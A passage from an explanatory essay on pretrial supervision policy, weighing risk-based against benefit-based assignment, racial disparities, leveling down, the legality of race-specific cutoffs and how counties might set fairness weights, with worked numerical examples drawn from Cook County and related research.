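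Some people would raise the more basic objection that a bail decision is inherently discretionary, so it makes no sense to ask what would have happened if the judge had chosen differently. Zhou answers by imagining an experiment that assigns supervision at random, but concedes that running one might be unethical. The objection seems weaker than the practical ones, since judges applying the least-restrictive rule are already supposed to consider whether a different condition would have been enough.

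### Who benefits from supervision in Cook County

Liu, Zhou and colleagues used the county's data to estimate and compare the effects of supervision on Black, white Hispanic and white non-Hispanic defendants. They also divided defendants by their risk of missing court.

Supervision reduced missed court dates slightly more for people at higher risk. This gives the risk principle some support, because a matrix that selects the riskiest people within a group will also tend to select those whom supervision helps most. But the average benefit was larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and white Hispanic defendants. A matrix that assigns the same level of supervision to people with the same risk would therefore put some Black defendants under surveillance for a smaller improvement in court appearance.

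An invented example shows what this implies for choosing whom to supervise. A court releases 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants and can supervise 500 of them. Defendants not in the table are at low risk and gain nothing from supervision.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number at high risk | 300 | 200 |
| Cut in their chance of missing court | 12 points | 18 points |
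| Number at medium risk | 200 | 100 |
| Cut in their chance of missing court | 8 points | 14 points |

If the court assigns supervision by risk, it supervises everyone in the high-risk row, which is 30 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants. This prevents 72 missed court dates. If the court assigns supervision by benefit, it first supervises all 300 white defendants in the table, then gives the remaining 200 places to high-risk Black defendants. This prevents 74 missed court dates and reverses the supervision rates, to 20 percent for Black defendants and 30 percent for white defendants.

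Choosing by benefit slightly improves court appearance and removes the extra supervision of Black defendants, but it creates a gap in the other direction. If Cook County's true effects resemble these, the county could supervise fewer Black defendants without accepting more missed court dates. Neither rule equalizes supervision rates here, which would be a separate goal. Under Zhou's weights, the court should supervise nobody in this example, because supervision lowers no group's risk by more than 20 points.

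In the example, the court can use race to predict who will benefit from supervision. A race-blind version would have to rely on facts such as age or charge, and would work only to the extent that those facts explain the difference in benefits. The effects of supervision are also much harder to estimate than risk, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without it.

It isn't clear why the benefits differ. Liu and colleagues suggest that the groups may differ in characteristics such as age or charge. Black defendants may also have been under a different kind of supervision, which the records would not reveal, or judges may have had hidden reasons for supervising them. The difference may not extend beyond Cook County, since Skemer and colleagues found no meaningful racial differences in the effects of New York City's caseworker program.

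The right response depends on the explanation. If supervision does less for Black defendants because more of them, like Luis, can't get time off work, replacing check-ins with evening hearings might help them more than either supervision or release alone. If hidden reasons produced the difference, there may be nothing to correct. If supervision consists mainly of useful services, giving it to the people with the largest measured benefits could deprive Black defendants of help.

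Liu and colleagues warn that their estimates can't support precise policy recommendations. Official guidance also doesn't settle whether to base supervision on risk or on benefit. The least-restrictive rule depends on what each condition achieves, while other guidance directs limited resources to the people least likely to succeed. Liu and colleagues argue that officials who want to watch higher-risk defendants more closely, even where supervision helps those defendants less, should defend that choice on moral grounds rather than assume it is efficient.

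## How should unequal supervision be weighed against accuracy and outcomes?

Officials who defend a supervision policy on moral grounds have to decide whether they want it to predict risk accurately, reduce missed court dates and crime, limit lost liberty, or share the burden evenly between groups. Progress on one of these goals can leave the others unchanged or set them back, though people often discuss all four as if they were one.

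### A better score with the same results

Suppose a court releases 1,000 people from each of two groups and has enough staff to supervise 200 of these 2,000 people. Each group includes 200 people with a high risk of missing court, and supervision would cut that risk by 15 percentage points for any of them. In group A, 150 of these high-risk people have a 50 percent risk and 50 have a 30 percent risk. In group B, 50 have a 50 percent risk and 150 have a 30 percent risk.

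The county's old score doesn't distinguish between the two risk levels, so the court draws lots among all 400 people to decide whom to supervise. A new score separates the levels correctly, and the court supervises the 200 people with a 50 percent risk.

| | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Group A under supervision | 10% | 15% |
| Group B under supervision | 10% | 5% |
| Gap | None | 10 points |
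| Missed court dates prevented | 30 | 30 |

The new score is more accurate, but it prevents no more missed court dates, because supervision helps people at both risk levels equally. It doesn't reduce the loss of liberty either, since the court still supervises 200 people. It only changes which people are supervised, and that creates a gap in supervision rates between the groups. If the people with a 50 percent risk were all like Luis, who can't get time off work, supervision wouldn't help them. The old score would then have prevented 15 missed court dates and the new one none.

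Liu and colleagues describe a similar case in a US program that predicted how long unemployed workers would draw benefits and required those with the longest predictions to attend job services. Researchers built a more accurate model, but found that the predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

Accuracy also does little if it doesn't change decisions. *Man and machine* concludes that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Letting the tool decide may not help either. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomized trial in which replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made cash bail decisions less accurate.

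A more accurate score can still protect people's freedom. In Broward County, Florida, women who scored 7 on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, reoffended about as often as men who scored 5, according to Corbett-Davies and Goel. A court that applied the same cutoff to both would detain some women who posed less risk than men it released. By taking sex into account, the court could detain fewer people without increasing crime.

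### The cost of fairness

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) is closely associated with the idea that equality between groups reduces public safety. In its model, a court can only detain or release people. Let *p* be a person's chance of committing a violent crime if released, and *c* the harm of detaining someone, measured in violent crimes. Detention prevents the crime, so detaining this person has a net benefit of *p* − *c*. The court does the most good if it detains everyone whose *p* is at least *c*, whatever their race. If a detention does half as much harm as a violent crime, the cutoff is a 50 percent risk.

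Suppose the court must also detain the same share of each racial group. A single cutoff won't do this if a larger share of one group is above it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule then detains the riskiest people within each group, which requires a different cutoff for each.

"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimates how much three fairness rules would reduce public safety. It uses the records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County and assumes that the court detains 30 percent of them. With a single risk cutoff, the court would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. The table compares the three rules with that single cutoff.

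| What the court must equalize across races | Share of detainees the single cutoff would release | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

These drawbacks depend on keeping the number of detainees constant, so for every high-risk person the court releases to even out the rates, it detains a lower-risk person it would otherwise have released. The crime figures also include arrests over two years, not just those made while a case is pending.

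### From risk to effect

Jail removes nearly all of a person's risk to the community, so detaining the riskiest people prevents the most crime. Supervision removes only part of the risk, and sometimes none. Setting equality aside, the best rule for supervision also uses one cutoff for everybody, but bases it on how much supervision would reduce each person's risk instead of on the risk itself.

Evening out rates therefore does less harm to outcomes with supervision than with jail. Suppose a court evens out its rates by choosing someone with a 20 percent risk in place of someone with a 40 percent risk. If the court is choosing whom to jail, the swap adds 0.2 expected offenses. If it is choosing whom to supervise, and supervision removes a quarter of each person's risk, the swap adds only 0.05. If supervision reduces the lower-risk person's risk by more, the swap lowers expected offenses and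 also makes the rates more equal.

Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, examined whether the riskiest people benefit most from help in five randomized trials, including ones of job training, small school classes and acupuncture for headaches. People who would have done worst without help benefited more on average in most of the trials, but risk left much of the variation in benefits unexplained.

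Sharma and Wilder found that choosing people by estimated benefit worked much better than choosing them by risk when the benefit estimates were accurate, even if the estimates were somewhat biased and even if the policymaker gave extra weight to the worst-off. But to get accurate estimates, they had to give their model some of the outcomes in advance. Most of the trials hadn't collected enough data to predict individual benefits well, and court records are usually a weaker basis for prediction because courts don't assign supervision at random.

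In Johnson County, Kansas, mental health outreach did work best for the people at highest risk of returning to jail. Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, ranked people with past mental health needs by this risk, and a county team then contacted some of them to offer help. More than half of the highest-risk group returned to jail within a year. The outreach result is encouraging for the risk principle, but it concerns mental health care rather than check-ins or ankle monitors.

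A county without good estimates of who benefits from supervision can reasonably start by assigning it according to risk. But it shouldn't assume that the resulting gap in supervision is necessary for better court appearance, since it doesn't know whether assigning supervision by risk improves appearance at all.

### Race-specific cutoffs and the law

Ranking people by benefit instead of risk doesn't remove the need for separate cutoffs. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) considers stakeholders who agree on how to rank people within each group but disagree about how to balance the groups. It calls a policy efficient if no alternative would be better for some stakeholders without being worse for others, and proves that every efficient policy sets a cutoff for each group. The cutoffs can be the same, but a policy that equalizes rates across groups will usually need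 different ones.

With race-specific cutoffs, a court might supervise a white defendant but not a Black defendant who would benefit just as much. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected such rules to face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test US courts apply to equal protection claims. The government would have to show that it had a compelling reason to classify people by race and had done so as narrowly as possible.

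In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel cited some affirmative action in college admissions as an example of a permitted use of race. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, so a race-specific bail rule would now be even harder to defend.

Opponents of a race-blind matrix with unequal results also have few legal grounds to challenge it. The Constitution forbids government policies with a discriminatory purpose, but an unequal result alone doesn't violate it. Federal laws against unjustified unequal effects apply mainly in areas such as employment and housing, although Corbett-Davies and Goel note that some states, including Illinois and California, have broader laws.

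Courts may be more willing to accept different treatment by sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved a risk tool that assesses men and women separately, because assessing them separately made the tool more accurate. The case was about sentencing, though, and the court did not rule on equal protection.

A rule that never uses a defendant's race can still narrow the racial gap. One of Zhou's methods does this by considering the racial makeup of each category of defendants, such as people with the same pair of scores. In the previous section's example, the disparity penalty changed the required cut in risk from 20 points for everyone to 22.5 for nonwhite defendants and 10 for white defendants. A race-blind version averages these two bars according to the makeup of the category:

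- 90 percent nonwhite: 0.9 × 22.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 21.25 points
- 60 percent nonwhite: 0.6 × 22.5 + 0.4 × 10 = 17.5 points

This simple average assumes that supervision works equally well for both races within a category and that judges respond to recommendations in the same way. The method applies the same standard to everyone in a category, whatever their race. It has little effect if all the categories have a similar racial makeup, and an opponent could still argue that the county chose its cutoffs for racial reasons. A county would probably face less legal risk if it redrew its matrix only to improve court appearance. Zhou estimates that this would narrow Cook County's gap considerably.

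Counties can also leave out facts that don't predict who would benefit from supervision. Zhou constructs an example in which two groups benefit equally from a treatment but respond differently to recommendations. Dropping the fact that predicted only the response cut the gap in recommendations from 12.3 percentage points to 0.9 and reduced the policy's value by just 1.4 percent. For bail, such a fact might be the courthouse, if judges in some courthouses follow recommendations more often but supervision works equally well everywhere.

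### Closing the gap by supervising more people

An equal-rates rule doesn't specify whose rate should change. In the earlier example, a court releases 1,000 people from each group and supervises its high scorers, 300 in group A and 200 in group B. Supervision lowers a high scorer's chance of missing court from 40 to 30 percent. Suppose it would also lower a low scorer's chance from 10 to 7.5 percent.

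| Policy | Group A supervised | Group B supervised | Gap | People who miss court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise all high scorers | 300 | 200 | 10 points | 300 |
| Raise group B's rate | 300 | 300 | None | About 298 |
| Move 50 places from A to B | 250 | 250 | None | About 304 |
| Lower group A's rate | 200 | 200 | None | 310 |
| Supervise nobody | 0 | 0 | None | 350 |

Raising group B's rate closes the gap without removing anyone from supervision. It puts 100 more people under supervision to prevent two or three missed court dates. Philosophers call this problem leveling down, meaning that a policy achieves equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

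A data-driven design can choose to raise group B's supervision rate if the county gives too little weight to the burden of supervision. Suppose the county would accept one more missed court date to spare 20 people from supervision, so that supervising 100 people counts as much as 5 missed dates. Raising group B's rate puts 100 more people under supervision and prevents 2.5 missed dates, for a net harm equal to 2.5 missed dates. Lowering group A's rate spares 100 people but adds 10 missed dates, for a net harm equal to 5, so the design would raise group B's rate.

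If the county would accept one more missed court date to spare as few as 12 people from supervision, then supervising 100 people is as bad as about 8.3 missed dates. Lowering group A's rate would do a net harm equal to about 1.7 missed dates, compared with 5.8 for raising group B's, so the design would supervise fewer people. The two options are equally harmful at 16 people per missed date.

The simplest safeguard is to forbid any change that raises a group's supervision rate. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) proposes a more general one, which first discards every policy that the county could improve for one group without hurting the other, then picks the fairest of the rest. The paper also shows that imposing a fairness rule from the start can leave both groups worse off. This method prevents leveling down only if the county counts supervision itself as a harm. If the county counted only missed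 court dates, raising group B's supervision rate would look like an improvement.

The political argument for sharing the burden of supervision anyway is that voters may tolerate surveillance of other people and object, perhaps pushing for reform, once it reaches their own neighborhoods. But the additional people under supervision would lose some freedom immediately, and reform might never follow.

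### When judges turn to jail instead

Lowering group A's rate spares 100 people from supervision, but judges might jail some of them instead. If a day under supervision is a third as bad as a day in jail, and both last equally long, the change reduces total harm only if judges jail fewer than a third of these people. If judges jailed 40, the county could report less supervision and no gap in supervision rates, but total harm would have increased, and group A would bear all of the increase.

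If supervision is less available, judges may jail some defendants they would otherwise have supervised. In New York City's caseworker program before 2020, roughly half of the participants near the eligibility cutoff would otherwise have faced money bail or detention. Zhou's estimates cover only released defendants, so we can't use them to estimate how often judges in Cook County would turn to jail.

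The risk varies with the defendant and with state law. Illinois judges can order detention only when a prosecutor requests it, so a county there could start by dropping supervision for people prosecutors haven't tried to detain. Prosecutors might respond by requesting detention more often, and the county would need to track their requests as well as jail admissions for each group.

### When supervision brings help

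A low supervision rate isn't an advantage if supervision is the main way to get useful services. In Johnson County, a group that the outreach team rarely contacted would have missed out on help.

Courts can avoid much of this problem by separating services from supervision requirements. A county could offer rides, reminders and treatment referrals to everyone awaiting trial, without requiring check-ins or punishing people who decline. It could then measure disparities in who gets help separately from disparities in who has to report. Making services voluntary could reduce their benefit if some people accept them only under a court order. An experiment could test this by offering the same services with and without an order.

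### When the groups' risks differ

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that people with similar risks should get similar treatment. When risk differs between groups, equalizing supervision rates usually means treating people with similar risks differently. In the table above, moving 50 places from group A to group B leaves 50 high scorers in group A unsupervised and puts 50 low scorers in group B under supervision. Someone in group B with only a 10 percent chance of missing court could reasonably object to being supervised just to equalize the rates.

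The objection is strong against exact equality when the number of supervision places is fixed. It is weaker when a county narrows the gap by supervising fewer people. Some high scorers in group A would still go unsupervised while similar people in group B were supervised, but nobody would be put under surveillance just to balance the figures. A county could also raise the cutoff for both groups, which would treat similar people alike and often, though not always, narrow the gap.

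Measured risk partly reflects policing, so Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violence instead of arrests for minor offenses. Missed court dates depend less on where police patrol, so differences in that risk are harder to dismiss as a product of policing. But even an accurately measured difference in risk justifies a difference in supervision only if supervision reduces that risk.

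The harm of supervision can also differ between people. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining a Black defendant might do society more harm than detaining a white defendant, which could justify different cutoffs. The advocates' concern about heavily watched communities suggests a similar argument for supervision. If each additional year of monitoring does more damage than the last, a court could require a larger expected benefit before supervising anyone who has already spent years under it. This rule wouldn't use race, but it would relax supervision for some people with long records, so the county would have to check its effect on court appearance and crime.

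### Giving a bad practice a better name

Some critics would object to researchers optimizing and auditing a supervision matrix at all, because this can make supervision look scientific and fair, and officials may then stop asking whether they should supervise so many people. Liu and colleagues argue similarly that predictive tools in public services can lend legitimacy to cost-cutting policies that keep help scarce. In 2020, California voters rejected Proposition 25, which would have replaced money bail with risk assessment. Part of the opposition came from advocacy groups concerned that risk tools were inaccurate and biased.

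Research on judges strengthens this objection. If algorithmic advice has only modest effects on their decisions, a new matrix could improve a county's reputation without changing much for defendants.

But refusing to redesign a matrix leaves the old one in use, along with judges' own habits. Supervising nobody can also come out best in the analysis, as it did under Zhou's weights in one of the previous section's examples. A county can guard against false legitimacy by including that option in every comparison and publishing the result even if it is embarrassing.

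### Ways to set the weights

A county can express its priorities by setting a minimum benefit that justifies supervising someone, capping the number of people supervised, or limiting the gap in supervision between groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the first two are equivalent in their model, because each minimum benefit leads the court to detain a particular number of people. They are also equivalent in the invented court with 500 high scorers, which supervises exactly those people under either a cap of 500 or any minimum between 0.025 and 0.1 missed court dates prevented per person.

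If the number of people the court releases doubles, a fixed weight on supervision lets the number supervised double too, while a cap of 500 forces the court to be more selective. With a fixed weight, the court treats similar defendants alike from one year to the next. A cap prevents the growth that advocates fear, but officials may treat it as a target and fill every place. A cap set as a percentage of releases, like the one Zhou used, would still let the total rise with the caseload.

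A hard limit on the supervision gap is easy for the public to understand and a court to check. But a county can meet it by supervising more of the less-supervised group or jailing more of the other. Changing recommendations alone sometimes can't bring the gap within the limit, so Zhou suggests calculating the achievable range before choosing one. A county that sets a limit should also cap total supervision and monitor the jail population separately.

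Officials could also ask the public how to balance these goals. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) considers a hypothetical program offering rides to court to clients of the public defender's office in Santa Clara County. Preventing the most missed court dates per dollar favors clients who live near the courthouse, and the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther away. With a budget of about $80,000, this approach would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. Policymakers who dislike that difference can add a penalty for unequal spending and accept somewhat lower attendance.

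To find out how large a penalty people might want, the researchers surveyed 136 Americans about an imaginary place where Black residents live farther from the courthouse than white residents. The vast majority would give up some of the program's overall benefit to provide more rides to Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted about half the rides to go to Black clients, but opinions varied widely within each party.

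The survey was small and asked about sharing a benefit. People who would share rides equally might feel differently about ankle monitors, especially if they thought crime would rise. Few members of the public are likely to face supervision, so a county should also ask crime victims and people who have been supervised.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest asking people to choose between pairs of realistic outcomes, which is easier than naming a weight. A county could ask residents whether they would accept ten more missed court dates to spare 100 people from supervision and close a 10-point gap. Public support wouldn't make race-specific cutoffs legal, however, and the researchers note that policymakers may have to use geography or income instead.

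Wanting equality doesn't necessarily make a policy harder to learn from data. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated how many people a randomized trial would need to find a nearly optimal policy, and the numbers were the same with and without a penalty for inequality. A county needs the trial to learn how much each kind of person would benefit, but it can calculate each group's share under any policy once it knows who its clients are.
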